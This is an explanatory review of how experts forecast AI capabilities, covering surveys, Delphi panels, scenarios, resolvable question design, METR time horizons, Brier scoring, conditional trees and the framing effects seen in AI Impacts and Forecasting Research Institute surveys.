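# Scenarios and Survey Questions in Expert Forecasts of Technology Capabilities

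## Surveys, expert panels and scenarios as ways to forecast technology

Technology forecasting is the study of what machines and methods will be able to do, when, and how widely people will use them. Some forecasters work statistically, by finding a quantity that has grown regularly and extending the curve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Few questions about technology have such regular data. For the rest, forecasters rely on expert elicitation, which is any structured procedure for getting judgments, usually probabilities or quantities, from people who know a subject.

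Experts can answer a direct question, work through a description of a possible future, or do both. The choice matters because the same experts may give different numbers depending on the question's wording and what they were thinking about just before.

### One problem, three methods

One question for forecasters is when an AI system will complete a week of software work unaided. This was an open question at the start of 2026. The best model that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured by then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours.

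In a survey, researchers put a fixed set of questions to many people, each of whom answers alone and usually only once. They might ask several hundred AI specialists for the probability that an AI system will do a week of software work by the end of 2027, then report the median and spread of the answers. The researchers would learn how opinions vary across the field, but not why one respondent answered 10% and another 90% unless they also asked for reasons. Even then, the two respondents would not hear each other's reasons.

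In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates from a panel and sends back a summary of the answers, often with the arguments of those at the extremes. The panelists then estimate again, and the process repeats for several rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep senior or talkative members from swaying the others, though whether Delphi panels outperform ordinary discussion has to be tested by experiment. The method also works for judgments other than dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used it to identify which research questions about AI forecasting deserve priority. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered four open questions. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and returned them for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 experts rated each question and method from 1 to 5 for both importance and feasibility.

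A scenario is a description of a possible future, detailed enough to reason about, with or without a probability attached. A scenario panel is a group of experts who build or work through scenarios together. For the software problem, such a panel could start from an argument in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Fixing one bug takes an hour and requires one person to understand the whole problem, while a month-long project can be split into pieces that different people build in parallel. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers, assign work to others and so handle projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

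The panel could turn the disagreement into two futures for 2028. In one, the splitting works and software firms run on teams of agents. In the other, agents finish every well-specified piece, and people spend their weeks writing the specifications. The panel would then ask what a firm or a regulator should do in each case, and which early signs would distinguish the two futures. It might well finish without estimating a date.

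### What would count as a week of work

Anyone who gives a probability needs to know which event it refers to. A resolvable question includes a stated rule for settling its answer later. A question about "a week of software work" is not resolvable until someone supplies such a rule.

One candidate is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the length of the tasks that a model can do, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the AI agent on more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

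P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the formula gives exactly one half. The vague problem now becomes a question that a stranger could settle: on December 31, 2026, will METR's published 50% horizon for any public model be at least 40 hours?

Cotra made a forecast on almost these terms in January 2026. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a trend that would take them to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for a possible recent speed-up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40, which implies a chance of roughly one in five for a 40-hour week. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model at about 12 hours, and Cotra had raised the year-end guess to over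 100 hours. METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update put recent models at tasks that take a human about one work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies on reporting by The Information.

Even a good rule for settling a forecast question can become unusable before the question's date arrives. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the latest models could do all but relatively few of its tasks. Its 12-hour estimate in February had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. A question with a 40-hour threshold therefore depended on METR building harder tasks in time. METR did build them, but Faisal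 reports that the human times for the new set are mostly estimates. A careful question writer says in advance what happens if the measuring organization changes its method or stops measuring.

A different rule can also reverse the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks from the company's own research, where the estimated success rate in October was 46% for work that takes a person two to four hours and 35% for four to eight hours. Both rates are below one half, even though the tasks are far shorter than a week. Success varied widely by the kind of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. At a stricter 80% success rate, Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, the latter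 after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts mislead people about real work.

METR's main published series uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and it takes its human completion times from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "week-long" task much sooner. Two forecasters who disagreed in January about whether AI could do a week of software work could both have concluded in November that they were right, one from METR's tasks and the other from OpenAI's.

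"Artificial general intelligence", loosely an AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is a broad target with many definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers at the RAND Corporation, notes that forecasting websites have to choose concrete criteria for it. Such criteria make the target narrower and easier to meet, so the dates from these websites are probably earlier than those from surveys with looser definitions.

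All the rules so far concern capability, meaning what a system can do on chosen tasks. Adoption, or how widely people use it, requires a separate forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the start of measurable effects on society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. Whether firms will hand week-long projects to AI also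 depends on price, liability and trust, and settling that question would require counting the firms that do so.

### What makes a forecast good

The plainest virtue is accuracy, the closeness of the forecast to what happened. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For N yes-or-no questions it is

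Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Take a forecast of 70% that the 40-hour threshold falls by the end of the year. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Cotra's implied 20% would score 0.64 on a yes and 0.04 on a no. (Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so published scores are not always comparable.)

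Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person says 90% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about seventy happen. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Measuring calibration also takes many settled questions, and none of the largest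 questions about AI have been settled. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to events without precedent.

Coherence, by contrast, can be checked before the outcomes are known. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the chance that AI does a week of software work by 2028 cannot be lower than the chance that it does so by 2027. Similarly, the chance that AI can do the work and most firms use it for that cannot exceed the chance that it can do the work. An incoherent set of forecasts must contain at least one error, though a coherent set can still be badly wrong.

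A forecast should also be useful for making decisions. A minister told that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance, and Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts. The experts on Gruetzemacher and colleagues' panel also ranked the problem of how to make forecasts guide action among their highest priorities.

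### Where the methods came from

Two of the three methods were developed at RAND, which did much of its early research for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran one of the first Delphi panels there. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. By 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon had applied the method to long-range questions about science and technology, including automation.

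Herman Kahn, also at RAND in the 1950s, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. He called them "scenarios", a word he took from film-making. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, of whom Pierre Wack is the best known, adapted the practice for business around 1970. Oil prices rose steeply in some of their scenarios, so Shell's managers had already considered that possibility when the 1973 embargo came.

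Surveys of AI researchers go back almost as far as the field. Those who attended its founding meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956 answered a poll about future progress, and in 1973 Donald Michie published a survey conducted after a lecture. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count twelve major surveys of experts and others between 2006 and 2020. The largest have asked when machines will outperform people at every task. The median year given for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in a study published in 2018, 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey.

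### Preparing for futures and putting odds on them

Scenario planners generally claim that people who have thought through several futures make sturdier plans and notice sooner which future they are in. They mostly don't claim to know which one will come. Sarma and colleagues take this view of AI and compare planning for it with defense planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Forecasters make a narrower claim that is easier to check. They say that their method produces probabilities anyone can score, and that the scores show over time whom to believe. A tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 did identify people and methods that beat the baselines by a wide margin.

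Scenario planners and forecasters can each fairly criticize the other's methods. A planner who offers four scenarios without probabilities can hardly be proved wrong, since any of them may come true and none was a prediction. A forecaster can earn an excellent Brier score on questions that are easy to resolve but matter to no one. Still, it would be a mistake to judge a scenario a failure because it did not happen, when its purpose was to expose a weak plan, or to dismiss a probability because it came without a story.

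Some work can be judged both on its accuracy and on whether it helps people prepare. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, follows one path month by month from the AI of its day to systems that improve themselves. Its defenders say that so much detail forces critics to name the step they doubt, and skeptics answer that a chain of plausible steps can still be implausible as a whole. Naam treats it as a forecast and finds that it overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The scenario charts specific numbers, so it can be tested this way, although the result depends heavily on Naam's choice of real work inside AI companies as the yardstick. A Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts, cannot show whether the scenario helped anyone prepare.

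Anyone who combines the methods has to decide their order, because experts may give a different probability after reading a scenario, discussing it or answering another question. The answer format may also change the probability they give. How large are these effects, and do they make forecasts more accurate?

METR and similar organizations can test frontier models, the most capable of their time, on only a limited number of tasks, and someone has to choose which ones. In its November update, METR added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation that its own staff could use. Should scenarios guide such choices, or do they direct attention to whatever makes the most vivid story?

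## Choosing which questions to put to experts

People who commission forecasts usually begin with a broad question. A research funder, for example, might want to know whether AI will transform research. An expert's estimate is hard to interpret unless the question defines how much change counts as a transformation, in which fields, and by what date.

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Philip Tetlock (2020), the psychologist whose team won the US intelligence tournament, recommend the "clairvoyance test" for such cases. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly would be able to answer it without asking what it means. For example, "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" does not.

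Passing the test has a price, as an example from McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, shows. They asked experts for early signs of danger from AI. One expert suggested watching for AI systems that help to develop AI systems, and gave the example of AI-written review articles displacing human ones. The question writers turned this into three conditions for 2026, at least two of which must hold:

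- Journals in the top half by impact factor have published at least three review articles that AI systems wrote alone.
- At least three apps that AI systems wrote alone are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of the most cited mechanical engineering papers of 2025 agree that they could not do their current research without AI.

This question is clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer, but three articles and three apps would be enough for a "yes", and a skeptic could accept that they existed without thinking that research had changed much. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) define the problem of measurement as the gap between what people can measure and what they want to measure.

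### Clear, resolvable, soon and informative

A question that a clairvoyant could answer may still be impossible to settle from the available records. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models with web access write 1,499 questions and settle them a few months later. A human forecaster then checked 100 of them and judged that three should be void. Two relied on sources that turned out not to publish the necessary data, and a US government shutdown had stopped data collection for the third. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions are void, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. Since the estimate is based on three void questions, its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, and the two rates could be equal.

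Questions also need to resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from the results. Most questions in the intelligence tournament concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Near-certainties would have done little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

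A second argument for near-term questions is that forecasts of more distant events are less accurate. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessers when events are three to five years away. The evidence for so short a limit is thin. *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, found that accuracy fell as events lay further off, but according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), the study had no data directly on whether forecasting beyond three or five years is futile. McCaslin and colleagues cite later work by Tetlock in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, though their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. The need for feedback is therefore a stronger reason to prefer near-term questions than any known limit on foresight.

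A question can meet all these conditions and still be useless. Scoblic and Tetlock distinguish the probability that Vladimir Putin will leave power within two years from what his departure would mean for relations with the United States. A good question is informative, meaning that its answer would change a forecast or decision that matters. Informativeness often conflicts with clarity. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Scoblic, quoted by Page and colleagues, say that the specificity needed for a resolvable question "precludes asking 'big' questions".

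### What a panel of forecasting researchers recommended

The 12 experts who completed the Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues also scored a list of forecasting methods, though most of them skipped some items. Three of the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, concern the choice between questions and scenarios:

| Method | Mean importance | Experts scoring importance | Mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
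| Identifying clear and effective forecasting targets | 4.29 | 7 | 3.67 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 7 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 9 | 4.08 |

A forecasting target is what a forecaster tries to predict. The gap of 0.10 between Delphi and scenario analysis is negligible, because the scores for each had a standard deviation of about 1 and partly different people scored the two. Clear targets have a larger lead, and their seven scores varied less (standard deviation 0.49). However, seven people who work on forecasting are a narrow sample, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues remark that choosing targets is part of elicitation rather than an alternative to the other methods. The scores support putting effort into choosing questions, but they don't show whether a Delphi panel or a scenario exercise would choose better ones.

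Gruetzemacher and colleagues adopt criteria for forecasting targets from Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance. A target should be well defined, possible to evaluate objectively, reasonably probable in the near term, and a sign of progress that decision makers can use. They think a Delphi panel of technical experts could produce targets that meet the first three conditions, but warn that officials might have no use for these targets, so they suggest asking policy professionals and executives which past forecasting questions would have helped them.

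They also propose using scenario analysis for "forecasting target generation". Several groups of PhD students in AI would work through the next one or two years of facial recognition, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons while facilitators recorded every step. Comparing the results would show how to improve the technique. For elicitation in general, they advise beginners against practicing on established experts, who are few and might refuse to take part again. They do not specify how a group would turn a described future into a question that someone can settle. Other researchers have tried at least three ways of doing this.

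### Question clusters

Scoblic and Tetlock start from finished scenarios. Their example is RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, titled "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". The four fit roughly on a grid whose axes are the strength of China's political leadership and of its economy. Together they cover nearly everything that could happen, so a planner who takes all of them seriously has little idea what to do.

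The analyst next picks one future and asks what early signs people would see if it were coming about. For "Triumphant China", Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking whether China will control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, by the end of 2020, whether Chinese economic growth in 2023 will exceed 10%, and when China's global television network will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. The questions cover different areas so that one misleading event cannot determine the whole judgment. Forecasters then give a probability for each, and the analyst watches whether the probabilities move in the same direction. As questions close, the analyst revises the scenarios and writes new clusters of questions.

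Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop maneuvers. Scoblic and Tetlock claim that forecasting questions have several advantages over these lists. Precise wording stops an analyst who already believes in a scenario from counting every troop movement as confirmation. Forecasts also give warning before anything happens, since a rise from 10% to 20% in the chance that China takes Taiwan would matter to the US Navy.

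Their article explains the method but does not test it. The analyst chooses the signs by judging which ones are diagnostic, and that judgment may be wrong. If forecasters thought growth above 10% very unlikely in all four futures, a "no" would hardly help to tell the futures apart.

### Future Indices

Page and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put a simplified version of Tetlock's idea into practice on Foretell, a forecasting website with about 1,000 registered users, mostly graduate students. They began with a grid for 2025 that crossed US-China tensions with the fortunes of the American AI industry. After consulting experts, they dropped the combination of falling tensions and a declining industry as unlikely. That left three scenarios:

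- *Tense Economic-Security Balance*, with high tensions and a booming industry.
- *Virtually Integrated*, with low tensions and a booming industry.
- *Domestic & Securitized*, with high tensions and an industry that depends on defense money.

They broke each scenario down into predictors, the nearer-term trends that would lead to it, such as rising US-China tension. Tension can't be observed directly, so they chose four metrics to represent it: trade between the countries, visas for highly accomplished Chinese workers, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. For each metric, they projected the historical data forward by formula and asked the website's users for their own forecast. The difference between the forecast and the projection is the "trend departure", which they divided by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval so that steady and erratic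 metrics could be compared.

For trade in 2021, the users forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156, or about 0.9. The departures for the other three metrics were 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the unweighted average for rising tension was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the airspace flights a tenth raises the average to 0.8.

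The final step would be to combine the predictors into a score for each scenario. Page and colleagues did not do this, because a second round of averaging would multiply any mistakes in the choice of metrics. Their own figures support this concern. They read the predictors one by one and concluded that the two high-tension scenarios were the most likely. But the metric for remote software jobs, which counts toward *Virtually Integrated*, had a departure of 5.2 in that pandemic year, and a plain average over the predictors would have put that scenario first.

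A trend departure shows where users expect a break with the past. It is useful as a warning, but it is not the probability of a scenario. Early results in CSET's *Crowd performance analysis*, which covers the first 16 metric questions to close, suggest that users might be good at spotting such breaks. According to CSET, Foretell became part of a larger forecasting program for the US government in January 2022.

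### How much an answer is worth

Question clusters and Future Indices both rely on judgment to determine how strongly an indicator bears on the larger question. Value of information quantifies this, and a forecaster can calculate it from three probabilities. Suppose the main event has a probability of 10%, and an indicator that people can observe sooner has a probability of 30%. If the indicator occurs, the forecaster would raise the probability of the main event to 20%.

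The forecast if the indicator does not occur, x, follows from these numbers, since the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one:

0.10 = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × x

x = (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.70 ≈ 0.057

So the main event would fall to 5.7%. The forecast has a 30% chance of moving up by 10 points and a 70% chance of moving down by about 4.3, which gives an expected movement of

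0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 4.3 ≈ 6 percentage points.

The upward and downward parts contribute 3 points each. They always balance, because a forecaster who expected their forecast to rise on average should have raised it already. The formula also shows when answers are impossible. If the forecaster gave the indicator 60% and kept the other two numbers, x would be negative. McCaslin and colleagues found that their forecasters often gave such incoherent answers at first, and their survey prompted people to revise them.

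An indicator that would change a forecast a lot can be less useful than one that would change it a little, if the first is unlikely to occur. For example, suppose an indicator would raise the probability of the main event from 10% to 50% but has only a 1% chance of occurring. Learning whether it occurs would change the forecast by an average of just 0.8 percentage points.

McCaslin and colleagues measure the value differently, by the expected fall in entropy. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the forecaster is sure and greatest at 50%. For a yes-or-no event with probability p it is

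H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the example, the entropy is 0.469 bits now and would average 0.438 bits once the forecaster knows the indicator's outcome, so the answer would remove about 6.7% of the uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage so that they can compare people who start from very different probabilities. Neither measure accounts for whether the answer would change a decision, and a funder who would act the same way at a probability of 5.7% as at 20% gains nothing from it.

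### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram whose nodes are events and whose links show how much each event would raise or lower the probability of what follows. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, used such trees between 2022 and 2023 to find questions about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

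Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, which the researchers defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewer then asked for events by an early date, typically 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They repeated this process for two later dates, so most interviews produced a short scenario of mounting danger, divided into steps. A team of question writers, which included the interviewers, turned the steps into 75 resolvable questions and adjusted thresholds that would have made an answer nearly certain.

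Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these judgments, together with rankings from colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a similar website.

Nine of the 13 fully rated interview questions scored higher than all ten from the websites. Among questions due to close by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The top question, at 6.3% of the uncertainty, was whether AI systems would cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, followed by a response that experts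 judged ineffective. The top website question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

The researchers had an advantage because they had designed their questions to be informative and mostly picked the promising ones, while the websites' users choose whatever interests them. McCaslin and colleagues say it is no surprise that their questions won. One person could also change an average a lot. The highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of their money, elections, the internet or housing. Its average score was 3.6%, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That superforecaster thought the event had a 0.5% chance and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The expected change in their extinction forecast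 was only a tenth of a percentage point, so the entropy measure can give a high score to a question whose answer would probably change the forecast very little.

The quick filter also worked poorly. It eliminated the question about a million deaths, which the researchers put back for a later survey. When 11 worried experts answered parts of the survey, a question the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half ranked second among the 2030 questions. Anyone who copies the method should be cautious about discarding questions based on one-minute judgments.

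A high score also doesn't show why experts would update their forecasts. The worried experts thought extinction was more likely if AI systems did visible harm first. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, objected that such harm might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the danger. Both effects are possible, and a conditional probability combines them. An official deciding whether to act after such harm would need to ask a further question about the government's response.

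How informative a question is also depends on who is answering it. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 17%. The most informative question for the experts was whether an AI system that was both highly capable and well aligned would exist by 2070, which the superforecasters ranked seventh of 13. The superforecasters ranked the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens fourth, while the experts ranked it twelfth. Some of these differences may be noise because so few people took part, but a panel that chose questions for only one group could easily miss the ones that would change the other group's forecasts. The superforecasters had already taken part in another of the institute's projects, in which skeptics and worried experts worked together to find the questions behind their disagreement.

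The experts also expected to learn less from questions that could be answered soon. They expected questions for 2050 and 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, and questions for 2030 only 0.63% (p = .043). The superforecasters saw almost no difference. Researchers who want answers within a few years may therefore be choosing the questions that the experts, who were the most worried about AI, find least informative.

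The process took more than 20 interviews and a team of writers, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend a lighter version with one or two questions per interview. Ten of the questions have been open to the public since August 2024 in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). When the first close in 2030, the researchers could ask the same forecasters about extinction again and check whether their views have changed as much as they predicted.

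## Choosing the wording and the form of the answer

After choosing an event, forecasters must decide how to describe it and what kind of answer to ask for. An expert can give a probability for a certain year, a year for a certain probability, odds, or a range with a stated confidence. These choices often produce a framing effect, a change in answers that comes from how a question is worded or structured when its content is meant to be the same. The effect would not occur if experts held exact beliefs and simply reported them.

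### Two ways to ask for a date

A belief about when an event will happen can be represented as a rising curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the event has happened within t years. Researchers can't ask for the whole curve, so they ask for a few points on it. They either give a year and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by then (a fixed-years question), or give a probability and ask for the year by which the event reaches it (a fixed-probabilities question).

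Take an expert who thinks that the chance of the event not having happened halves every 20 years, so that F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20). With three points in each form, the expert's answers would be:

| Form | Given in the question | Expert's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10, 20 and 40 years | 29%, 50% and 75% |
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% | 3, 20 and 66 years |

All these points lie on the same curve, and an analyst could recover it from either row.

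Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used both forms in a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, the first of a series by the research group AI Impacts. They turned each respondent's three points into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Its cumulative curve is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

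where k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) makes the total probability equal 1. A computer searches for the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's points as small as possible. The expert in the table is an easy case, with k = 1 and θ of about 29 years. Most people's answers don't lie exactly on any gamma curve, since there are three points and only two numbers to adjust.

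The group forecast averages the individual curves year by year. Its 50% date is when the average probability reaches 50%, which can be far from the average of the individual 50% dates. Suppose two respondents have curves of the same shape as the expert's, but one reaches 50% after 10 years and the other after 100. Their average curve reaches 50% after about 26 years, while the average of their two dates is 55 years.

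Fitting a curve also attributes beliefs to respondents that they never stated. If a skeptic answers 6%, 11% and 21% for 10, 20 and 40 years, the fitted curve reaches 50% after roughly 120 years. The skeptic said nothing about dates beyond 40 years and may think the event will never happen, but a gamma curve always climbs toward 100%.

### A gap of 17 years

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled comparison of the two forms in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to each form for the whole survey. One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

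The combined 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away (about 2057) among those given the fixed-years form. The 2047 date that AI Impacts published gives the two forms equal weight. Respondents were assigned to a form at random, so a difference in opinion between the two halves is unlikely to explain the gap.

The effect had already appeared in 2016, in all of the survey's questions about timing and in the pilot studies before it, and AI Impacts found it again in 2022. Fixed-years questions consistently produced later dates than fixed-probabilities questions. Grace and colleagues noted in their paper on the 2016 survey that earlier surveys about human-level AI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting used fixed years. The form of the question alone could therefore explain some of the difference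 between an older survey and a newer one.

Nobody has established why answers to the two forms differ. The years named in a fixed-years question may make 40 years seem like a normal wait for the event. Curve fitting may also contribute, since a skeptic's 50% date in that form depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In the other form, skeptics have to give a date themselves, though some wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years.

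The gap between the two forms of the question casts more doubt on the dates than on the change between surveys. The 2022 survey, with both forms combined, put the event 37 years away. Both 2023 figures were closer, the later one at 34 years, so the shift toward earlier dates does not depend on the form. But the published date moved by 13 years, less than the gap between the forms, so switching forms between surveys could have hidden the change or doubled it. In an earlier survey, AI Impacts had mistakenly asked about 40 years in this question and 50 in the others, and it repeated the mistake in 2023 to keep the results comparable.

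Some respondents also misread the questions. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave incoherent probabilities that were lower for later dates. Others typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. The researchers removed the incoherent answers and converted the calendar years to numbers of years.

Small changes of wording sometimes have no visible effect. AI Impacts tried two definitions of AI safety research, one with an extra example about bias in AI models, and respondents gave the research almost the same priority under both (p = .564). Other changes have effects that are hard to justify. One group of 1,321 researchers gave a mean probability of 16.2% (median 5%) that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A second group of 661 was asked only about such outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI,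 and gave a higher mean of 19.4% (median 10%).

These answers are incoherent, since the second event is one way for the first to happen. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern in much smaller groups. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair only as a description of their rough size. They found a much larger gap, of about 70 years, between answers about all tasks and answers about all occupations, although those questions also differed in what came before them.

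### Percentages and odds

Very small probabilities seem to be even more sensitive to the form of the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100, and it surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their answer for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

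The institute then asked the same graduates a different question. It showed them about ten events of known probability, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and had them answer by filling in X in "1 in X". Their median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for extinction from any cause had been 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000.

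The institute published the result in its 2023 report, which it introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The test changed both the form of the answer and the accompanying examples, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A reader of the announcement suggested separating the two by showing some people odds with only common events as examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a given number on a die, and showing others percentages with rare events.

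The examples seem to have influenced the answers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explains that the team repeated the survey without the rarest examples. Several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was as small as any risk could be. If so, an answer of "1 in 30 million" reflects the list of examples more than a judgment about AI.

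Asking for percentages can inflate estimates for very unlikely events. People rarely deal with probabilities below 1%, and a respondent who thinks "very unlikely" may write 2% or 5% without having any such number in mind. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at perhaps 15%.

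All of these respondents came from the public. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the test on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity below the announcement, expected a smaller effect among them. Most of the experts had already formed considered views on the risks, so the question would influence their answers less, and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public. Grace and colleagues make a similar argument about AI researchers. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so a few more examples of rare events would probably not lower their answers radically.

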